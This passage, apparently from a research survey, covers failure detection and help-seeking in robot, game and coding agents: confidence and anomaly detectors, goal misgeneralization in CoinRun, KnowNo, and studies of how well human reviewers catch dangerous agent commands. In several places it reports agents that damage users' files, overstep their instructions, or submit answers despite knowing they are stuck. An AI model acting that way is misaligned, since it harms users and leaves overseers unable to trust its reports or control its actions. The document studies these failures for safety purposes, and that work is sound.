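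VLA-TuG lost 20 to 29 points on unseen tasks in every test. On the physical robot, where only one task was held out, its score of 25.8 is close to what random alarms would achieve. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on seen tasks in three of the six tests. One of those tests held out a skill, and on that skill it was the worst, at 15.9. An engineer who chose a detector by its results on familiar tasks could easily pick one that fails on unfamiliar goals.

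These figures are much lower than SAFE's AUROCs partly because the measure is stricter. It does not count late alarms or detections that require flagging more than 40% of successful runs. The two measures cannot be compared directly, but scores on both drop clearly on physical robots.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the drop by making SAFE's data more varied. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions and ran the policy again. They used the new runs to train the probe and set its threshold, then tested on larger changes, including new objects and tasks on a physical robot.

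Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over nine threshold settings. For π0-FAST on the physical robot, F1 rose from 0.75 with SAFE to 0.81 with the wider data. For π0, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But failures were so common that flagging every run would have scored 0.77 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0. With the wider data, the detector therefore beat this trivial rule for π0-FAST but still fell short of it for π0.

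The study also reports that AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST and from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0. These values are calculated from the nine threshold settings instead of the full range of scores, a method that gives 0 to a rule that flags everything. They are useful for comparing the two detectors, but a value of 0.38 does not mean that the detector ranks runs worse than chance.

### False alarms on new tasks

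Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal calibration on successful runs. SAFE's threshold changes during a run because its score naturally grows. Gu and colleagues calibrated it on successful runs of seen tasks, so the bound on false alarms applies to new runs of those tasks. On unseen tasks, the false alarm rate stayed near the chosen rate on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. No rival score stayed near the chosen rate on all five benchmarks either.

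Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often a calibrated threshold kept false alarms within the permitted rate. They made 14 splits of the data, trained a probe for each and set thresholds at several permitted rates. With an ordinary conformal threshold, false alarms stayed within the permitted rate in at most 21% of the splits (3 of 14) on unseen tasks, compared with 57% to 71% on seen tasks. Some calibration sets will exceed the rate even when the guarantee holds, which makes the seen-task result less worrying, but the drop to 21% reflects the new tasks.

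Their alternative, Learn-then-Test, searches for thresholds that satisfy both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection with 90% confidence. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, depending on the permitted rates. In the other splits, the false alarm limit held on unseen tasks 40% to 86% of the time. That is much better than 21%, but part of the improvement comes from excluding the splits where the probe was weakest. The formal guarantee still covers only seen tasks.

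Knowing both rates also allows an engineer to estimate how much an alarm means. If a fraction π of runs fail, the detector catches at least a fraction β of the failures and it flags at most a fraction α of the successes, then

P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose β is 0.7 and α is 0.2. If 40% of runs fail, at least 70% of alarms are real, but if 5% fail, that lower bound drops to about 16%. On unfamiliar goals, an engineer usually doesn't know β, α or the failure rate, and the results above suggest that α in particular will be higher than planned.

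### Flags before the first movement

To refuse a goal in time, the agent needs a score that is available before the arm moves. The policy computes its first vector from the opening images and the instruction, so random network distillation, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbors and the first term of SAFE's sum can all provide a score at that point. The scatter among sampled plans in FIPER is also available then. Disagreement between successive plans is not yet available, because it requires at least two plans and, in VLA-FAIL, heavy smoothing over many more.

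A score that raises alarms early may be uninformative. When Römer and colleagues used random network distillation alone on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, its alarms came after 2% of the run on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.55, which is close to chance. Averaged over all five tasks, FIPER's combined rule raised its correct alarms after about 30% of the run. By then a robot may have moved the wrong object or spilled something.

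SAFE provides more encouraging evidence. It compared the probe's alarms, at a permitted false alarm rate of 15%, with the times when people watching the failed runs said they would have taken over. For π0 and π0-FAST, the probe often raised the alarm first. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step.

This result is the closest to refusing a goal in advance, but it comes from one of the three benchmarks where false alarms exceeded the permitted rate. The first vector also contains no information about how the attempt is going, so the probe may have learned which instructions and starting layouts this policy tends to fail on. That would be useful for refusing those tasks but might not carry over to an unfamiliar goal. A direct test would measure the AUROC at the first step alone, separately for seen and unseen tasks.

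Other failures probably can't be detected at the start. Some failed runs looked fine to the human annotators until time ran out, and Gu and colleagues suspect that detectors have trouble with these too. A missed grasp may result from a small slip that the opening image doesn't show. Flags during the run can still prevent damage, but the person alerted must take over a moving robot instead of answering a question.

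### Turning a flag into better behavior

Better failure warnings do not by themselves make a robot succeed more often. Godwin retrained OpenVLA so that its confidence would be higher in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but average success on the 100 test runs fell from 58% to 55%. The three retrained versions succeeded on 58, 54 and 53 runs. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a gain. Retraining a policy to improve its warnings can also change its actions, which a separate probe does not do.

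Podolinsky and colleagues used their probe to pause the robot and then corrected its course. In one demonstration, the probe raised an alarm as the arm was about to drop a bowl into the wrong side of a drainer, and a nudge to the left led to success. They present these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often such corrections work. The probe also predicts the type of failure, which could help in choosing a correction, but these predictions are less accurate on unseen tasks.

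Sun and Song measured gains from using a fallback. Their robot follows its ordinary policy while the nearest-neighbor score is below a threshold and switches to the fallback when the score is above it.

1. Take the action plan that the policy is generating.
2. Use a learned model to predict the vector that would result from the plan.
3. Measure the distance from the predicted vector to the nearest expert demonstration.
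4. Adjust the plan to reduce that distance, and repeat this over the last steps of generating it.

The learned model trains on the demonstrations and on runs by half-trained versions of the policy, so its training data includes cases where the robot goes off course. Success rose from 68% to 85% on a task in which two arms move an object, from 27% to 39% on hanging a tool, and from 65% to 75% on LIBERO-10. Some of the gain came from the additional data. Retraining the policy on the successful extra runs, without steering, reached 79%, 29% and 71% on the same three tasks.

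This fallback suits a robot that has drifted away from a familiar task. It could do harm when the goal is unfamiliar, because the nearest demonstration may be for a different goal. If someone asks the robot to put a cup on a new shelf, the correction would tend to pull its arm toward the shelves in the demonstrations.

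## A game agent that can ask an expert for help

Sun and Song's fallback steers a robot back toward demonstrated behavior, which doesn't help an agent that has learned to pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent could hand control to someone who knows the right goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin when it has been moved.

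The CoinRun agent is not goal-conditioned, since it sees only an image of the game and its task never changes. But the coin's position indicates where to go, as a goal input would. When the coin is in the middle of the level, where it never appeared in training, the agent shows goal misgeneralization, competently pursuing the wrong goal. Confidence scores should be poor at detecting this because the agent remains confident in its actions.

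### One step of help at a time

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weak agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and at every time step a rule decided whether to use its action or the expert's. The weak agent did not learn from this help. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and hitting a monster or running out of time earned nothing. The researchers ran each experiment with 1,000 random seeds.

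They compared the average reward of different rules for when to ask at the same ask-for-help percentage, the share of time steps on which the agent asks. They did not penalize the agent for asking, since the appropriate penalty varies so much between applications.

Five of the rules use the weak agent's own action choice. Its network gives each possible action a number called a logit, which it converts into a probability, and the agent then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. The agent asks for help in these cases:

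- The highest probability is below a threshold.
- The highest logit is below a threshold.
- The probability of the action it drew is below a threshold.
- The logit of the action it drew is below a threshold.
- The entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly, is above a threshold.

With three possible actions, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09. With an entropy threshold of 1, the agent would ask for help only in the second case.

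The researchers set the thresholds by running the weak agent on its training levels and recording each score at every step. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability falls below the 20th percentile of the values recorded on those levels.

The weak agent earned more with each of the five rules than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the results did not differ significantly between rules. But a threshold that flagged 20% of steps in training also flagged very close to 20% in the changed levels, and the shares were similarly close at other percentiles. A score that flags the same share of steps in both settings at every threshold has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling them apart. Overall, the agent was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training.

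The agent asked for help most often after it reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so it had almost no practice standing by the wall without a coin there, while running past the middle of a level was familiar. The same kind of gap in the data made the goal cell unreachable in FourRooms.

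A score based on expected reward might be even less useful. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, the part of the CoinRun agent that predicts future reward, had learned to associate reward with a location rather than the coin. It would therefore tend to predict the most reward as the agent reached that location, even if the coin was elsewhere.

Late requests still raised the reward, presumably because the expert could sometimes walk back to the coin before time ran out. If a robot asks for help after cracking the wrong egg, the expert cannot undo the mistake.

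### Deep SVDD on images and features

Trinh and colleagues next looked for unusual observations instead of uncertain actions. They used Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), an anomaly detector that Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network f to map familiar inputs x₁, …, xₙ as close as possible to a fixed point c, by minimizing

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖²

along with a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new input x is its distance from c. Suppose c is (1, 1) and familiar images land at points such as (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.01. An image that lands at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2 and stands out clearly.

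This training encourages the network to ignore whatever varies among familiar inputs. At the extreme, a network that mapped every input to c would have a perfect training score and detect nothing, so the usual design omits certain constants from the network to prevent this. But training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so a misplaced coin may not move the output away from c.

The researchers trained one Deep SVDD detector on raw images from the training levels and another on the weak agent's features, the vector in the second-to-last layer of its network. They again used percentiles of the training scores as thresholds. The detector trained on raw images barely outperformed the five confidence rules. The researchers suggest that the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters. The detector trained on the agent's features did clearly better.

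### Asking at random

The random baseline, which asks for help with the same fixed probability at every step, did about as well as both versions of Deep SVDD. It significantly outperformed the five confidence rules.

The likely reason is timing. Suppose an agent passes the coin at step 50 of a 100-step run, reaches the wall at step 80 and asks for help on 20 steps in total. A random rule makes about 10 of those requests before the agent passes the coin, while a rule that reacts only to the wall makes none. Deep SVDD on the agent's features also asked for help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin in the middle. Its advantage over the confidence rules therefore seems to come from asking earlier rather than from detecting the coin.

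An expert's action is usually better than that of an agent pursuing the wrong goal, so replacing some of the agent's actions tends to raise the reward whichever rule chooses them. The earlier result that asking always helped therefore doesn't show that a detector picks the right moments to ask. To show that, the detector has to beat the random baseline at the same rate of requests.

### How much better asking could be

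To find out whether a better rule was possible, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two policies directly on levels with random coins, where each policy chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's at every step. An engineer could not normally do this, because it requires access to the deployment setting in advance, but it gives an estimate of what a good rule could achieve.

Both policies did far better than every other rule, and better than the expert playing alone, so the weak agent must have been the better player on some steps. Under the abstention rule, asking for help on those steps would have been a mistake even with no penalty for asking, because the expert was more likely to fail than the agent.

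One policy saw the raw images and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The other saw only the weak agent's features and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It mostly asked near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. A sizable share of its training levels had the coin on a ledge, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy with no information about the coin.

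Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by running right, so it did not have to learn what a coin looks like. If this conclusion is right, no score computed from those features can respond to the coin, just as no score could distinguish the goals (3, 8) and (3, 0) once the encoder had dropped y.

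The coin may not be entirely missing from the features. The evidence that it is missing comes only from the behavior of one policy trained on them, and asking at ledges may have worked well enough that the policy never learned to use a faint trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their CoinRun agent missed the moved coin less often than this estimate predicts, even when every training coin was at the far right. That suggests some sensitivity to the coin, though it was a separately trained agent. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to find the coin from the features, as Jiang and colleagues did for the requested object in robot policies.

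A missing coin also cannot be the whole reason the detectors did poorly. The policy trained on the features did far better than Deep SVDD did with the same features, though it had no more information. The features contained information about when the expert's help was worth having, such as whether there was a ledge. Deep SVDD didn't use this information because it flags unusual features, and a ledge is not unusual.

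### Nineteen environments and a price for help

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments in the preprint *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, which is the source of the figures here. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is named after the problem of learning to yield and request control. It revised the number of methods and the comparison between confidence scores and Deep SVDD.

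The environments are three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. In each, a novice agent masters the training tasks and then faces harder or altered ones, with an expert available. One puzzle, for instance, grows from a 5 by 5 grid to an 8 by 8 grid. The robot tasks come from CLIPort, in which the arm follows instructions in ordinary language. They are tested with new object shapes and colors, which makes them the closest match to a goal-conditioned agent given unfamiliar goals. The video games include CoinRun, but its test levels are harder versions of the training levels, so they mainly test a lack of skill rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

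Each request for help deducts α × R̄ points from the agent's score, where R̄ is the expert's average points per step on the test tasks and α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert earns 8 points over 40 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each request deducts 0.1 points, and an agent that asks at every step ends up with 4 points. If the novice alone earns 3 points, always asking scores higher than never asking when α is below 0.625. The researchers scored each method at six values of α and used the area under the resulting curve to summarize its performance.

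The novice never meets the expert before the test, so choosing a threshold is difficult. Danesh and colleagues use a rehearsal on the training tasks:

1. Train a deliberately weaker copy of the novice, for example by halving its training.
2. Let the weaker copy play the novice and the full novice play the expert.
3. Try a range of thresholds in this setting and keep the one that earns the most after paying for help.

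The weaker copy should do about as badly in training as the novice will do in the test, so that the rehearsal is realistic. The engineer therefore needs a rough idea of how the novice will perform after deployment. The researchers left out several environments where they could not produce a suitable copy, so the remaining 19 all suit the method.

They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 individual policies. The count of 23 includes several versions of the same method with different inputs.

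| Method | Versions | Rule for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 3 | Always, never, or with probability 0.5 |
| Tuned random rule | 1 | With a probability chosen in rehearsal |
| Confidence scores | 5 | When the novice's action probabilities or logits indicate low confidence |
| Deep SVDD | 7 | When the image, the novice's features, its action probabilities or some combination looks unusual |
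| Policies trained on the test setting | 7 | Learned with the expert present, from the same seven input combinations |

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Only the first 16 methods are usable without access to the test setting. If chance decided which of 16 equally good methods won each environment, the luckiest would usually win three or four, so the win counts are what one would expect if no method had a general advantage. The tuned random rule again did well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments.

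Confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. This reverses the CoinRun result, where Deep SVDD on the agent's features did better. The comparison may have disadvantaged Deep SVDD. The researchers left its settings at their defaults and spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest training scores, but they used percentiles as the candidates for confidence scores. If most anomaly scores lie between 1 and 2 but one reaches 101, ten equal steps give candidates such as 1, 11 and 21, so the agent can ask almost always or almost never but not in between. The appendix also describes the agent as asking when its anomaly score is below the threshold, the opposite of the rule in the main text. This may just be a writing error, but if the code worked that way, the agent would have asked about the most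 familiar observations.

In three environments, including a grid with a gap in a wall of lava, the best detectors came close to the policies trained on the test setting. The researchers attribute the grid result to a clean separation between the agent's confident moves and its uncertainty near the lava, where it needs help. CoinRun with a misplaced coin is harder because the novice moves confidently past the coin.

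### Why the detectors fell short

Danesh and colleagues divide each method into a part that proposes rules for asking and a part that chooses among them, then replace one part at a time with an ideal version. Choosing the threshold on the real test setting instead of in rehearsal made little difference in most environments, though it did in CoinRun. Replacing the proposed rules with policies trained on the test setting improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The gaps were largest on the robot tasks. On four of the five, even the weakest policy trained on the test setting did at least 20.9% better than the best usable method.

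The researchers conclude that the usable methods fail mainly because they consider only simple rules, such as one threshold on one score. Their experiment doesn't fully support this. The replacement policies are neural networks that can learn complicated rules, but they also trained with the real expert on the real test tasks, and either difference could account for the gain. An engineer could separate the two by training the same kind of network in the rehearsal setting, with the weaker copy as novice and the full novice as expert. If it did no better than a threshold, the gain would be due to training in the test setting.

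Among the policies trained on the test setting, those given raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those given only the novice's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn uncertainty information that another network can easily extract. The differences were small in the grid puzzles, where the observations are simple and the novice's features already capture most of what matters.

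This does not necessarily conflict with the Deep SVDD results on CoinRun, where the agent's features were a better input than raw images. Deep SVDD has no information about which differences matter, so it may benefit from features that leave out the background. A policy that learns from rewards can find the coin in the raw image by itself.

### Other experts and other ways to ask

The expert in the experiments above was good at the test task. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker one. Their agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes, and when its uncertainty passes a threshold, it asks a language model for the next move. The prompt includes the agent's suggested move, which the language model can approve or override. The language models could not solve the task alone and earned close to zero reward on the test maps. On new maps of the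 same size as the training maps, asking gave no consistent gain. On 8 by 8 maps, the agent earned 0.79 alone and 0.71 when it could ask a language model with 3 billion parameters. But on maps of a different size from the training maps, the agent and language model together earned 0.95.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers run the agent's network 100 times, switching off a random 20% of its units each time. They compute an epistemic part, which is high when the runs disagree, and an aleatoric part, which is high when each run spreads its probability over several moves. They add the two, which always gives the entropy of the average probabilities. If two runs give two possible moves probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the epistemic part is 0.37 and the aleatoric part is 0.33. If both runs give (0.5, 0.5), the parts are 0 and 0.69. Both sums are 0.69, so the rule treats the cases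 alike, although only the first indicates missing data. The rule is therefore close to the entropy score in the CoinRun experiment, and it would probably do no better on an agent that confidently runs past the coin.

Asking for help may also let an agent learn safely where some mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent with a mentor can learn to do nearly as well as possible while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. If requests grew with the square root of time, for instance, an agent would ask on 10% of its first 100 steps but only 1% of its first 10,000. The proof assumes the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states, which would be hard to do safely with features like the CoinRun agent's. If those features omit the coin, a level with the coin in the middle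 looks the same as a training level, and the agent would apply what it learned there without asking.

When engineers can still train the agent, changing its training may be simpler than detecting its mistakes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Nobody has to know the wrong goal in advance, but some of the available levels must make the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and the reward must be reliable there. Sometimes no such level is available. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, but its training gave no basis for deciding whether the goal was the color or the shape. For such cases, the minimax paper points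 to the CoinRun work on asking for help.

### Training an agent to ask

Training an agent to ask for help is the main alternative to adding a detector afterward. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, study this in coding agents, which receive their goals as text. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The agent can question a language model that simulates a human and reveals a detail only if the question targets it.

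Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the details and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The drops overstate how poorly the agents asked, because an agent must recover every missing detail to pass. Claude recovered 61% of the missing details by asking. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of recovering each detail, it would find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time. It would succeed at least once in the three attempts the benchmark allows about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's observed rate.

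Most of the missing details were not apparent from the request. Claude recovered 61% of them when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had to ask without inspecting it. Checking only the goal before the agent starts work would therefore miss most of these problems. Recognizing a problem did not always prevent failure either, since in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

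The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight language model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a useful question and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Counting only these points, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being useful. At the end, the model also earned points equal to the fraction of missing details it had found. On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, the trained model asked more useful questions, found more of the missing details and passed more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other.

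This is better evidence of transfer than the detectors on the physical robot arm provided, but training and testing used the same simulated human and the same way of creating gaps. Every task also lacked something, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would ask when nothing is missing, as Gopher did with "6 + 2".

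## Asking a person: what it costs and when it protects

The expert that helped the CoinRun agent was a trained policy that answered instantly at every step. A person is slower, gets tired and may not know the answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the best-known robot system that asks a person what to do.

### Several plausible actions

KnowNo's planner is a language model. It chooses each step as follows.

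1. The model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four candidate actions, A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers the resulting multiple-choice question, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or, if none is right, stops the robot. If E is right, the person supplies the missing action.

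Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the robot asks. If it gives 0.93 to the plastic bowl, the robot acts.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration on 400 scenarios with known right answers. For a target of 85%, the right option stays on the list in at least 85% of new scenarios from the same source. If the person always picks the right option when it is listed, the robot's plan is right at least that often. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Labeling the scenarios took them 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones.

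The table shows results on physical robots. The targets were 75% for sorting toy food by a person's tastes and 85% for jobs in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a chosen level.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
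| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help almost doubled the completion rate in the sorting task, but the robot asked in nearly every run. These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less. In the kitchen, the robot's plans were correct 11 percentage points more often than its tasks were completed. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out successfully, so a dropped bottle doesn't count as an error.

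A weaker language model makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them. The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, which the experiments assume always happens. If people picked a wrong option in 10% of the kitchen questions, the rate of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

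### Requests unlike the calibration scenarios

KnowNo suits ambiguous requests because the right action is usually among the candidates, and the model can divide its probability between them. When a request is out of support, all four candidates may be wrong because the model writes them by following examples from familiar scenes. The threshold may also be unreliable because it was set on scenarios unlike the current one.

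Suppose someone asks the robot to heat soup in a foil-lined carton, and the scene description says only "carton". If the model assigns 0.95 to microwaving it, only one option remains, and the robot acts without asking. Option E could prevent this, but only if the model detects that its list is inadequate. A list of several wrong options would do less harm, because the person would see it and could stop the robot.

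The success guarantee from conformal calibration doesn't always hold when conditions change. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into formulas that specify a robot's task, and uses conformal calibration to decide when to ask for help. On unfamiliar scenarios, it succeeded 79.5% of the time against a target of 95%. Its reported help rate at that target was 0.37%, so it seems to have made most of these errors without asking. Raising the target to 97% increased success to only 80.5%.

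*CoFineLLM* (2025) reports a better result for a robot planner calibrated on one set of missions and tested on another. The comparison method kept the right plan among its options in 95.1% of cases and asked for help in 11.7%. The paper's training method cut the help rate by almost half and still met the target. An engineer can't tell from the calibration data alone which of these outcomes to expect on new goals.

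### Explaining an unfamiliar object

Sometimes a person can help without choosing the action, by telling the robot which familiar object the new one resembles. *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this on a robot arm with two tasks. The first was to sweep organic trash in one direction and recyclable trash in the other, after training on M&Ms and crumpled paper. The second was to put an object in a mug, after training on pens and markers. The new objects included Doritos, thumbtacks, a pencil and a battery.

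The system works as follows.

1. Compare the policy's vector for the current camera image with its vectors for the training images. If they are too dissimilar, ask the person for a description such as "match pencils with pens".
2. Among training images with the arm in a similar position, find those in which the matched objects overlap most with the new scene.
3. Check which actions the policy would take for these images. If they differ clearly, for example by sweeping in opposite directions, ask the person to refine the description.
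4. Otherwise, average the vectors of the best-matching images and give the result to the policy in place of the real one.

On new objects, a person's help raised success by about 76 percentage points over the policy alone on both tasks, with ten runs per object. Two versions that found similar training images without a person succeeded in 33% and 37% of sweeping runs and in none of the mug runs. The person supplied knowledge that image similarity did not. For example, the unaided policy could line up its wiper with the Doritos, but it often swept them the wrong way because their appearance didn't show that they were organic.

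The robot asked the person an average of 5.2 times in each Doritos run, which lasted 80 time steps. It also asked 3.8 times when sweeping the crumpled paper it had trained on, so its questions were only a weak sign of novelty. Some of the questions about the paper were probably useful, since the unaided policy swept it the wrong way in 30% of runs, but the person had to stay available throughout.

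The method also requires a familiar behavior that suits the new object, because an analogy can't provide a new kind of motion. If the robot knows no such behavior, Gupta and colleagues suggest that it should ask for a demonstration, but it would first have to recognize that it needs one.

### The daily workload

Suppose a fleet of robots receives 10,000 goals a day, of which 1% are out of support. A detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the familiar goals, which the robots would have handled correctly. It sends 90 + 495 = 585 goals to people and misses 10 unfamiliar ones. If each question takes two minutes to answer, reviewers spend a total of 19.5 hours a day on them.

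The next table varies the rates while the detector still catches 90% of unfamiliar goals.

| Unfamiliar goals | False alarm rate | Flags per day | Unfamiliar goals flagged | Unfamiliar goals missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 509 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 1% | 189 | 90 | 10 | 6 |
| 1% | 5% | 585 | 90 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 1% | 20% | 2,070 | 90 | 10 | 69 |
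| 10% | 5% | 1,350 | 900 | 100 | 45 |

When unfamiliar goals are rare, the workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Making them ten times rarer cuts the number of flags only from 585 to 509 a day, but lowering the false alarm rate to 1% cuts it from 585 to 189. FIPER, a robot failure detector, flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes. At those rates, the fleet would produce about 3,560 flags a day.

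The 90 unfamiliar goals also include many that the robots could have reached alone. If the robots did as well as GOAT, which reached 68% of its out-of-distribution goals, about 29 of the 90 would have failed. Only one flag in 20 would then prevent a failure, so under the cost rule for abstention, asking about every flagged goal would be worthwhile only if a failure were more than about 20 times as bad as a question.

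### What reviewers catch

These figures hold only if the person judges every flagged goal correctly. The largest body of evidence on this comes from coding agents, which often ask a user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone does not show that users are careless.

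A controlled test provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

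If the fleet's reviewers were no better than these testers, they would stop about 12 of the 90 unfamiliar goals sent to them. Counting the 10 that the detector missed, 88 of the 100 would go ahead. That is probably too pessimistic for a robot supervisor, since the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own work at stake. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. But the decline during a session suggests that false alarms, besides wasting time, may make reviewers less likely to catch the real problem.

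Asking users fewer questions may not restore their attention by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users wrote standing rules about what an agent could do alone and when it had to ask. These users saw fewer requests for actions that overstepped their instructions than users of the other designs did, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under these rules, users had approved 133.

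The form of the question may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, so the user can compare it with what they want. KnowNo's list of options may also hold attention better than a yes-or-no request, because the person can't just approve it, but Ren and colleagues did not test this.

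People may also lack the information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A flag that reads only "unfamiliar goal, proceed?" would have the same weakness.

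### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the agent's work between a user message and its next stop.

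The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify unclear requests (13%) and to get confirmation before an action (11%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask needless questions. These figures therefore measure how often a deployed agent asks, but not how many failures its questions prevent.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This approach suits a coding task, where a user can often reverse a mistake, better than it suits a robot that is already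 pouring hot soup.

### Recognizing a blocked task without stopping

An agent must also act on its own judgment that a task is impossible. In October 2026, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested this with GPT-5.5 on tasks in a computer terminal and in retail customer service. They altered feasible tasks to make three kinds of blocked task:

- An infeasible task lacks something it needs, or asks for an unsupported operation.
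- An ambiguous task has conflicting or incomplete requirements.
- A trap looks feasible until the agent reads something during the work, such as a record showing that an order belongs to another customer.

In one example, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should report this and stop.

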